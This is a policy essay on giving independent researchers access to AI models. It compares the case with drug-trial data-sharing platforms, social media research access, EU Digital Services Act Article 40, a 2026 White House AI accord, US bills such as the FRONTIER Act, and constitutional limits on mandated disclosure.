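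Sharing data can also signal that a company is "willing to be held to a higher standard", according to a view quoted in Clinical Research News' *Johnson & Johnson Invests More Data In YODA Project* (2017). In 2019, Jennifer Miller and colleagues found some evidence that companies care about how they look. When they scored large drug companies on data sharing, 25% met the full standard. They showed the companies their scores and gave them 30 days to improve, after which 33% met it.

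The companies that joined were mostly large. Modi and colleagues report that 18 of the 20 biggest drug companies by revenue belong to PhRMA or EFPIA. Large companies have more to gain from public trust because it affects dozens of their products, and they can more easily afford staff to prepare data. Few copied Johnson & Johnson. In early 2020, 12 drug companies used CSDR, 11 used Vivli and one used YODA. However, some companies on the shared platforms let others judge proposals. Bayer, for example, says it takes no part in the Vivli panel's decisions.

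Plausibly, the first companies shared trial data in response to scandal and the EMA's plans, and the rest followed because of lower costs and their peers' example. No study has separated these motives, and there are too few early cases to do so statistically.

### How much researchers have used the data

| Platform | Date of count | Trials listed | Requests | Approved | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
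| YODA (Johnson & Johnson) | August 2018 | 270 | 100 | 90 | 12 |
| CSDR | April 2024 | 3,072 | 757 | 484 | 129 |
| Vivli | October 2026 | 8,711 | 2,233 | 1,054 | 646 |

YODA has since grown to list more than 500 trials, and by 2023 its data had led to over 100 publications. CSDR has shrunk from the more than 3,500 studies it advertised in 2018, and several of its former sponsors, including Roche and Lilly, now use Vivli. Companies that can switch platforms have some leverage over them, since a dissatisfied company could take its data and fees elsewhere.

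Researchers have asked for much less than companies have offered. *Data sharing and reuse in clinical research* cites a review of three early platforms which found that researchers had requested only 15.7% of more than 3,000 datasets. YODA's figure was higher, at 68% by 2018, partly because Johnson & Johnson prepared most trials only after someone had asked for them. Vivli also reports that researchers have withdrawn 865 requests, more than a third of the total, and that it has denied 281. Its list of denials includes proposals to Pfizer and Takeda that fell outside those companies' sharing policies.

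Few researchers have used the data to check a company's original findings. Of the first 23 GSK requests to reach a signed agreement, only one sought to reanalyse a study because of concerns about the company's reporting, according to *Best practice for analysis of shared clinical trial data*. At YODA, 24 of the first 100 proposals aimed to validate earlier results. Most researchers had new questions, such as which patients benefit most.

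Reanalyses of trials have had mixed results. In 2014, Shanil Ebrahim and colleagues found 37 published reanalyses, of which 13 changed the conclusion about which patients doctors should treat. Only five of the 37 came from entirely independent teams. In 2018, Florian Naudet and colleagues took a less selective approach, requesting the data behind 37 trials in two journals with strong sharing policies. They got it for 17, reproduced the main results of 14, and didn't overturn the conclusions of any. The findings may differ because people who publish a reanalysis usually suspected a problem to begin with. The platforms' usage figures don't show how many of their publications contradicted a company.

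The best-known reversal concerns Paxil. In 2001, a journal article on GSK's Study 329 reported that the drug worked and was well tolerated in adolescents. Zarin and Tse (2016) recount in *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* that an independent team used GSK's portal to examine the patient-level data and concluded in 2015 that the drug was neither effective nor safe for adolescents. GSK had let outsiders discredit its own study, although by then it had already faced penalties for its conduct and regulators had warned about the drug for a decade.

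Johnson & Johnson says that none of the worst cases people predicted in early discussions has happened. Ross and colleagues found no instance of researchers passing on data. Good safeguards are probably part of the reason, but the platforms have also received fairly few requests, mostly from people with no dispute with the company.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The data from a clinical trial don't change after the trial ends. A researcher who waits five months for data from a 2015 trial can still answer her question, and doctors may still be prescribing the drug. AI models go out of date much faster. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If it had followed Johnson & Johnson's 18-month rule, it would have opened the model to outside researchers in November 2026, when it was already selling much stronger ones.

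Stolen trial data could expose patients' private information, but an AI model with its safeguards removed could help someone break into a hospital's computers. A secure environment works well for tr data because the individual records stay inside and researchers take out only harmless averages. It protects less well against misuse of AI because the model's answers can themselves be dangerous, and researchers have to read them to do the study.

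Drug companies also have better protection from rivals than AI developers do. A patent stops a competitor from selling the same drug, even one that knows everything about the trials. AI developers depend more on secrecy, because a rival that learns a training method can often use it without anyone finding out. Some drug companies, such as AbbVie and InterMune, feared competitors too, but the data they later shared through platforms revealed little about how to make a better drug.

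The FDA receives patient-level data before it approves a drug and can rerun the company's analysis, so outside researchers are unlikely to find something in the submitted trials that no official could have seen. The FDA doesn't always get everything, though, as GSK's omissions on Avandia show. No regulator routinely holds an AI model's checkpoints or training records. Outsiders who study them are therefore more likely to discover something new, which makes their access more valuable to the public and more worrying for the developer.

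For these reasons, YODA's low refusal rates are weak evidence of how a developer would treat requests to study its newest model, but better evidence for older models. A model that a developer has stopped selling resembles a completed trial, since its behavior no longer changes and bad findings do less harm to sales. Giving researchers access to it still carries some risk, because old models can share training methods and weaknesses with new ones. But a postdoc could learn a good deal from a year-old model about how fine-tuning affects refusals.

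Johnson & Johnson's arrangement would also work for AI, with the developer setting the scope of access and an access broker choosing the researchers. The broker could likewise withhold applicants' names from the developer. The developer would keep its say over the risks it understands best but could not reject researchers it dislikes. Publishing what is unavailable and why, as YODA does for trials, would then matter even more, because a developer could otherwise set the scope so narrowly that the broker had no useful access to give.

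The drug platforms' experience also suggests that a broker should start small. Companies spent money preparing data from thousands of trials that nobody requested, while YODA wasted less by preparing most data only on request. A broker for AI models could ask researchers what they need before developers build tools for them. It should also budget for technical help, because many approved trial projects failed after the researchers had obtained the data.

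An agreement like the one YODA's researchers sign would ease one of an AI developer's legal worries. YODA's agreement bars researchers from using the data for litigation, so a plaintiff's expert can't pose as an academic to collect evidence. But it can't stop a court from ordering a researcher to hand over findings. It also leaves researchers free to publish results that hurt the company, and a similar clause for AI would have to do the same.

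## Whether participation can stay voluntary

Drug companies have shared trial data through outside platforms for more than a decade, though no law requires it. Social media companies promised researchers similar access but withdrew or narrowed most of those promises within a few years. AI developers' promises of outside access are also voluntary, and developers will keep them only while doing so benefits them more than breaking them would.

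### When a promise lasts

Game theorists study this problem as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice again and again. If a developer had to choose only once, it would withdraw access whenever that paid. When the choice recurs, it also has to consider what it will lose later. It stays in a voluntary scheme if

*g < q × [P + b × δ / (1 − δ)]*

Here *g* is the one-time gain from quitting today, and *b* is the yearly benefit that the developer loses once others know it has quit. *P* is any immediate penalty, and *q* is the probability that others notice. *δ* (delta) is what a dollar next year is worth to the developer today. If *δ* is 0.8, $1 a year starting next year is worth $0.80 plus $0.64 plus $0.51 and so on, for a total of $4.

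Suppose, using invented numbers, that membership of a scheme is worth $4 million a year to a developer in credibility and saved vetting costs, and that the future benefits of membership are therefore worth $16 million today. If the developer quit, it could skip an outside study, release its next model three weeks earlier and gain $10 million.

| Situation | Gain from quitting | Expected loss | Result |
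|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone notices; no penalty | $10m | $16m | Stays |
| 50% chance that anyone notices | $10m | $8m | Quits |
| Same, with a $5m penalty | $10m | $10.5m | Stays |
| Everyone notices, but a rival is about to release a stronger model | $25m | $16m | Quits |
| Everyone notices, but the developer cares less about later years (δ = 0.6) | $10m | $6m | Quits |
| Everyone notices, but quitting would bury a report that costs $30m in sales | $40m | $16m | Quits |

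A commercial race can therefore break a scheme by making three weeks more valuable and by making later years seem less important to a company that thinks the next two years will decide who wins.

A contract can address the damaging report more easily than the race. If the evaluator may publish what it has already found even after the developer ends the study, quitting no longer saves the developer the $30 million. The gain from quitting falls back to $10 million, so the developer stays.

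The formula also assumes that a developer that quits can't rejoin. If it can rejoin after a year, it loses only one year's benefit, worth $3.2 million today, and quitting is profitable even if everyone notices. A scheme that lets developers rejoin therefore needs a larger penalty for quitting.

Developers can usually withdraw without announcing it, by approving fewer projects, answering more slowly or offering an older model. Even OpenAI and Apollo Research, which both know the terms of Apollo's pilot, have publicly disagreed about how narrow it became. Outsiders would notice such changes more often if every evaluator published what it requested and what the developer refused, as Transluce plans to do.

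It's also unclear who would impose the penalty for quitting. Other developers could retaliate by closing their own programs, but that would hurt researchers more than the company that quit. So the penalty would have to come from customers, governments or a contract.

### How platforms withdrew access

Social Science One was an early attempt at an access broker. Facebook announced it in April 2018, weeks after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford led it, and charitable foundations paid for it. The Social Science Research Council, a nonprofit, ran the review of proposals. Facebook would supply data but not choose the researchers or approve their papers.

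The researchers waited almost two years for the main dataset. Facebook's lawyers worried, with some reason, about privacy law, and its engineers had to add statistical noise so that nobody could identify users. In 2019 the foundations set a deadline and said they would start to withdraw if Facebook missed it. Facebook released the data in February 2020. The next year Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that the numbers didn't match figures Facebook had published elsewhere. The company had left out about half its American users. It apologised and called this an error.

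The broker controlled which researchers got access but not what they received. Its main threat was that the foundations would take their money elsewhere, and this was weak because Facebook would have lost little.

Researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory, including Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, collected data without relying on Facebook's cooperation. They asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020 and disabled their accounts in August 2021, citing its privacy obligations under its 2019 settlement with the FTC. An FTC official replied that the settlement didn't prevent exceptions for good-faith research.

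Twitter had been the most generous platform, letting approved academics collect up to 10 million tweets a month for free from 2021. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and in February 2023 it announced the end of free access. *Wired* reported that large-scale access would cost at least $42,000 a month. In a survey that autumn, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research counted more than 100 studies that researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed. Twitter's data had become more valuable to companies that train AI models, so free access meant giving up more revenue. Musk also cared less about the goodwill that free access had earned.

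In August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow popular posts on Facebook and Instagram. Journalists had repeatedly used its data in unwelcome stories about which posts did best on Facebook. Meta said that the replacement, the Meta Content Library, offered more complete data. Academics can apply for access through the University of Michigan, but most news organisations can't use it.

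In these cases, the companies may have acted to avoid criticism, but privacy, cost and a change of owner also played a part. Each company could end or restrict access on its own without owing the researchers anything. Drug companies have had less reason to stop participating, because data from an old trial rarely threaten a current product and few researchers ask for them.

### How Article 40 replaced the promise with a duty

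The EU's Digital Services Act made researcher access a legal duty for platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, eligible researchers can ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts and view counts, but they have to go through a regulator to get data that isn't public.

Suppose a sociologist in Lyon wants to know whether TikTok's recommendations lead teenagers to videos about extreme dieting. She applies through an EU website. TikTok's European base is in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes the decision, though the French regulator can assess her application first. She has to show that she:

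- belongs to a research organisation and is independent of commercial interests
- has disclosed who funds the study
- can keep the data secure
- needs this data to study a systemic risk, such as harm to minors
- will publish her results free of charge

The Irish regulator has 80 working days to decide whether to send TikTok a formal request for data. TikTok then has 15 days to ask for a change, but only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would put security or confidentiality at risk. It must also suggest an alternative, and the regulator then has 15 days to rule. TikTok doesn't choose the researcher and can't refuse the request because it dislikes her question.

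Platforms must also publish an overview of the data they hold. This partly solves the problem Wagner described in the Meta election studies, where academics couldn't ask for data they didn't know about.

The regulator's route did not open until October 29, 2025, three years after the EU adopted the law, because the Commission first had to write detailed rules. Someone who applied on the first day could have waited until about the end of February 2026 for the regulator's decision and longer for the data, which is slow even compared with the drug platforms.

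Enforcement has also been slow. The Commission opened its case against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, the first fine under the Act. The Commission found that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data, partly through terms that barred eligible researchers from collecting it themselves. The fine also covered X's paid check marks and its advertising archive. X challenged the fine in court, and senior US officials called it an attack on American companies.

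Platforms responded differently. TikTok extended its research interface to Europe in 2023, and Meta opened its Content Library that November. X set up an application process but fought at least one applicant in court. In February 2025, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, immediate access to public data about that month's German election. X contested the order, and the researchers still did not have the data when the election took place.

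In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to request public data. The legal duty to provide access didn't make the companies cooperate willingly, but it did get programs opened, and it gave researchers someone to complain to when a company refused. The NYU team had no such recourse when Facebook disabled their accounts.

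### The White House accord

Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, draws on the same history in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He says that Congress failed on social media by leaving companies to regulate themselves, and he wants the law to require independent monitors inside all AI companies.

The Trump administration chose a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

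1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

In the third layer, the company engages an outsider to examine its controls. Academics who want to study a model do not benefit directly.

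The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with accepting responsibility for safety.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when officials met the companies, with SpaceX now standing in for xAI, and set some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for its controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The promise about the board is weaker still, because each company only "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January, according to the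 White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company faces no penalty for missing a date.

The deadline may change little at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already host outside evaluators, but the other companies have more to do. It will be easy to see whether they have hired an auditor by the deadline, but harder to tell how much time the auditor had and whether it saw training records or only slides.

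A signatory that quit could still face new laws, which the accord leaves room for, or retaliation from a government that can delay its next model. But the threat of legislation deters only companies that believe it, and they may not, because the president told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that were before Congress by December 4, 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

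| | Who evaluates the developer | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | None |
| FRONTIER Act | An auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government must approve each advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the company | Government can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |

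The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. In June, groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Obernolte's name was on the July text, but he hasn't formally joined Trahan's later revision.

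The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million over the previous three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire a third party every year to check that they follow it. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, though the developer can pay for the audit.

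The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that each higher tier also carries the duties of the lower ones. A very large developer would therefore need both the yearly audit and a licensed verification organisation, which judges whether the plan itself is good enough. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favor of the bill, says verifiers would report to the government at least twice a year.

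Two details of the July text could help independent researchers. Giving a third party a model mainly for evaluation wouldn't count as deploying it, so a developer could admit a researcher without triggering the duties that come with a release. Verifiers could also use subcontractors if they described them in their license applications, so a verifier could hire a university laboratory to run fine-tuning experiments. But the laboratory would be answering the verifier's question, and the arrangement would give a postdoc no claim to access for her own research.

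Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official. Like FRONTIER, the act relies on verification organisations to do the testing.

The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Jacobs, one of the bill's three sponsors, argues in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that "no industry gets to police itself". Unlike METR or Apollo, government evaluators would not need to compete for invitations. But they would be even further from the academic model, because they would be officials with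 a regulator's priorities. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it immediately, developers would largely control access until mid-2028.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the developers they evaluate, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk, through one of three listed dangers, of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much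 weaker than FRONTIER and says it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now.

The draft shows that a leading developer is willing to support compulsory outside evaluation. Anthropic already hosts METR, so a law that made its rivals do the same would remove some of the advantage they get from not doing so. Anthropic has much less reason to ask for a law that lets a broker send it academics, because it would have to admit people it doesn't admit now.

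### The case against a mandate

A law requiring every developer to have an evaluator can't ensure that competent evaluators exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that relies on private assessors and notes that the country would have to build that industry from scratch. Mandatory testing before release would also be limited by the staff and tools of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office.

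The shortage looks manageable if the law covers only the largest developers. If five of them each release four major models a year, and each model requires six people for four months, the work would take 40 full-time specialists. Any one evaluation organization would struggle to spare that many today, but companies of this size could afford them. The Institute suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than private assessment. Guaranteed demand would also give people a reason to train as evaluators, which a pledge doesn't do because a company can drop it next year.

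Experience with Article 40 better supports another objection, that companies do only the minimum the law requires. A developer could admit the required number of researchers but give them an old model, a slow interface and nobody to ask for help. A mandate might even weaken the reason for doing more. METR's desk at Anthropic helps the company stand out from its rivals, and would do so less if every developer had to provide one.

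Developers could still exceed a legal minimum. Anthropic, for example, could stand out by letting evaluators see more or by redacting less. The companies that offer the least, which voluntary schemes miss, would have to improve. A regulator could also measure what researchers receive, such as the share of approved projects that finish, instead of counting invitations.

Rules written in 2026 may be useless by 2028. If the EU Code had been written a few years earlier, its list of access terms might have left out the model's written reasoning, because few models produced it then. The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid this problem by having licensed organisations judge whether a company's plan is adequate, instead of fixing technical standards in law. The Foundation for American Innovation praises this approach. Fathom, which has long promoted such verifiers, argues that competition would keep them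 improving their methods while they were all held to one public standard.

The drawback of this flexibility is that verifiers may compete for customers by being lenient. Under the July text, the government can revoke a verifier's license if a model it verified turns out to be too dangerous, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. That punishes leniency, but it also gives verifiers a reason to protect themselves by listing every conceivable flaw, and a developer given 200 recommendations may miss the most important one.

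Security is the strongest objection to extending a mandate to academics, because a model without safeguards can do more damage than a platform's records. A developer that runs its own program can turn away an applicant on a hunch. Under a system like Article 40, it would have to persuade a regulator, which may know less about the danger and won't bear most of the consequences of a mistake.

The objection is much weaker for older models and for work on a developer's own servers. A law could require broad access to models that are already public, allow fine-tuning of last year's model under supervision, and restrict access to models without safeguards to cleared evaluators. Developers could object on security grounds, as platforms can, but would have to explain the danger to someone who can overrule them.

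### What the Constitution allows

American law also limits Congress's power to force companies to reveal secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the chemical company Monsanto had given the EPA data on its pesticides so that it could sell them. It objected when the agency planned to disclose some of the data and use the data to assess rivals' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may have to pay a company if it discloses its secrets after promising to protect them. The pesticide law made that promise from 1972 to 1978. But Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted after 1978, because it knew the new terms and chose to submit the data in return for permission to sell.

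If a law specified in advance what AI developers must let outsiders see as a condition of releasing a model, it would closely resemble the pesticide rules after 1978. Requiring developers to publish records of training runs that finished before the law passed would be riskier.

Courts have since narrowed that reasoning. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state each brand's ingredients, which it could then publish. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court said that the government can't treat the ordinary sale of raisins as a special benefit that growers must give up property to receive. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* because that case involved permission to sell dangerous chemicals. A model that can break into computer systems seems closer to those chemicals than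 to raisins, but a company might argue the reverse about its customer-service chatbot.

These cases are a greater obstacle to publication than to access, because information shown only to people bound to confidentiality remains secret. A mandate that required developers to show sensitive evidence to such people, and allowed only their conclusions to be published, would take much less from the developer than one that required publishing the evidence.

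The First Amendment also limits laws that force companies to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. A court could also block a law that made developers publish their views on whether their models are politically biased. Requiring developers to let a researcher measure the bias wouldn't force them to say anything.

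### Between a promise and a mandate

Congress could let developers decide whether to join a scheme but hold them to its terms once they do. This would be a middle option between a pledge with no penalty and a duty that covers everyone. The EU–US Data Privacy Framework already works this way for companies that transfer Europeans' personal data. American companies choose whether to sign up, and the FTC can act against those that break their public commitment.

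An AI developer could promise a broker that it will give twelve months' notice before leaving and let approved projects finish, and post a bond that it forfeits if it breaks either promise. In the example with the damaging report, a $30 million bond would raise the cost of quitting from $16 million to $46 million, more than the $40 million gain from quitting. But a developer that expects a damaging report wouldn't post the bond in the first place, so this design only prolongs the commitment of developers that already intend to cooperate.

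A second design would make access compulsory but let the developer satisfy the duty through any accredited intermediary. Similarly, American public companies must have their accounts audited but can choose the auditor. The FRONTIER Act would apply this design to evaluators. A law that applied it to independent research would also have to specify how many projects a developer must support and at what depth, and provide for accrediting brokers to choose the projects.

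Developers that choose their own broker can avoid one that is slow or careless with secrets, but they can also look for one that admits few critics. A regulator could assign brokers at random, as researchers assigned pollution auditors in Gujarat, or let developers choose but require each broker to publish the topics it turned down.

A third design would keep access voluntary unless participation fell below a set level, at which point a legal duty would take effect. The threat of a mandate would serve as the penalty that the accord lacks. But politicians may never carry out the threat, as happened with British newspapers. After a phone-hacking scandal, Parliament passed a law in 2013 that could make publishers outside an officially recognised regulator pay both sides' legal costs, even in cases they won. Ministers never brought the provision into force, and most large newspapers stayed out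 of such a regulator. Parliament repealed the provision in 2024.

The trigger should therefore work automatically and apply to each developer separately. If it depended on the industry average, a company could withdraw and rely on its rivals to keep the average up. The trigger should also depend on the number of completed projects at each level of access, because a developer can join a scheme without approving any projects.

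Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to adapt the size thresholds that determine which companies a law covers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so the law could eventually cover fewer companies even if training a dangerous model became cheaper.

| Design | Who takes part | What stops a developer from quitting | Main weakness |
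|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary entry, binding terms | Developers that choose to join | Notice period, bond, FTC action | Careless companies stay out |
| Duty met through any accredited intermediary | All developers above a size threshold | Fines or a blocked release | Developers look for a lenient intermediary |
| Mandate if participation falls | Volunteers, then any developer that falls short | The mandate itself | Politicians may not enforce it |

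These designs suit different kinds of access. A developer is most likely to quit because of a race or a bad finding when outsiders are evaluating its newest models, so the second design fits that work best, at least for the few companies large enough to afford it. Credits for public models can stay voluntary because they cost developers little and reveal few secrets. For fine-tuning of older models, which falls in between, voluntary entry with binding terms would let a broker show that it can handle the work safely, and a trigger would give developers a reason to join.

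The 18 months before the SAFE AI Act takes effect could serve as a trial period. Congress could exempt a developer from a duty to admit independent researchers if, during that time, the developer supported a set number of projects that a broker chose. Developers would know how much voluntary access would exempt them from the mandate, and Congress would have evidence about whether brokers work before requiring anyone to use one.
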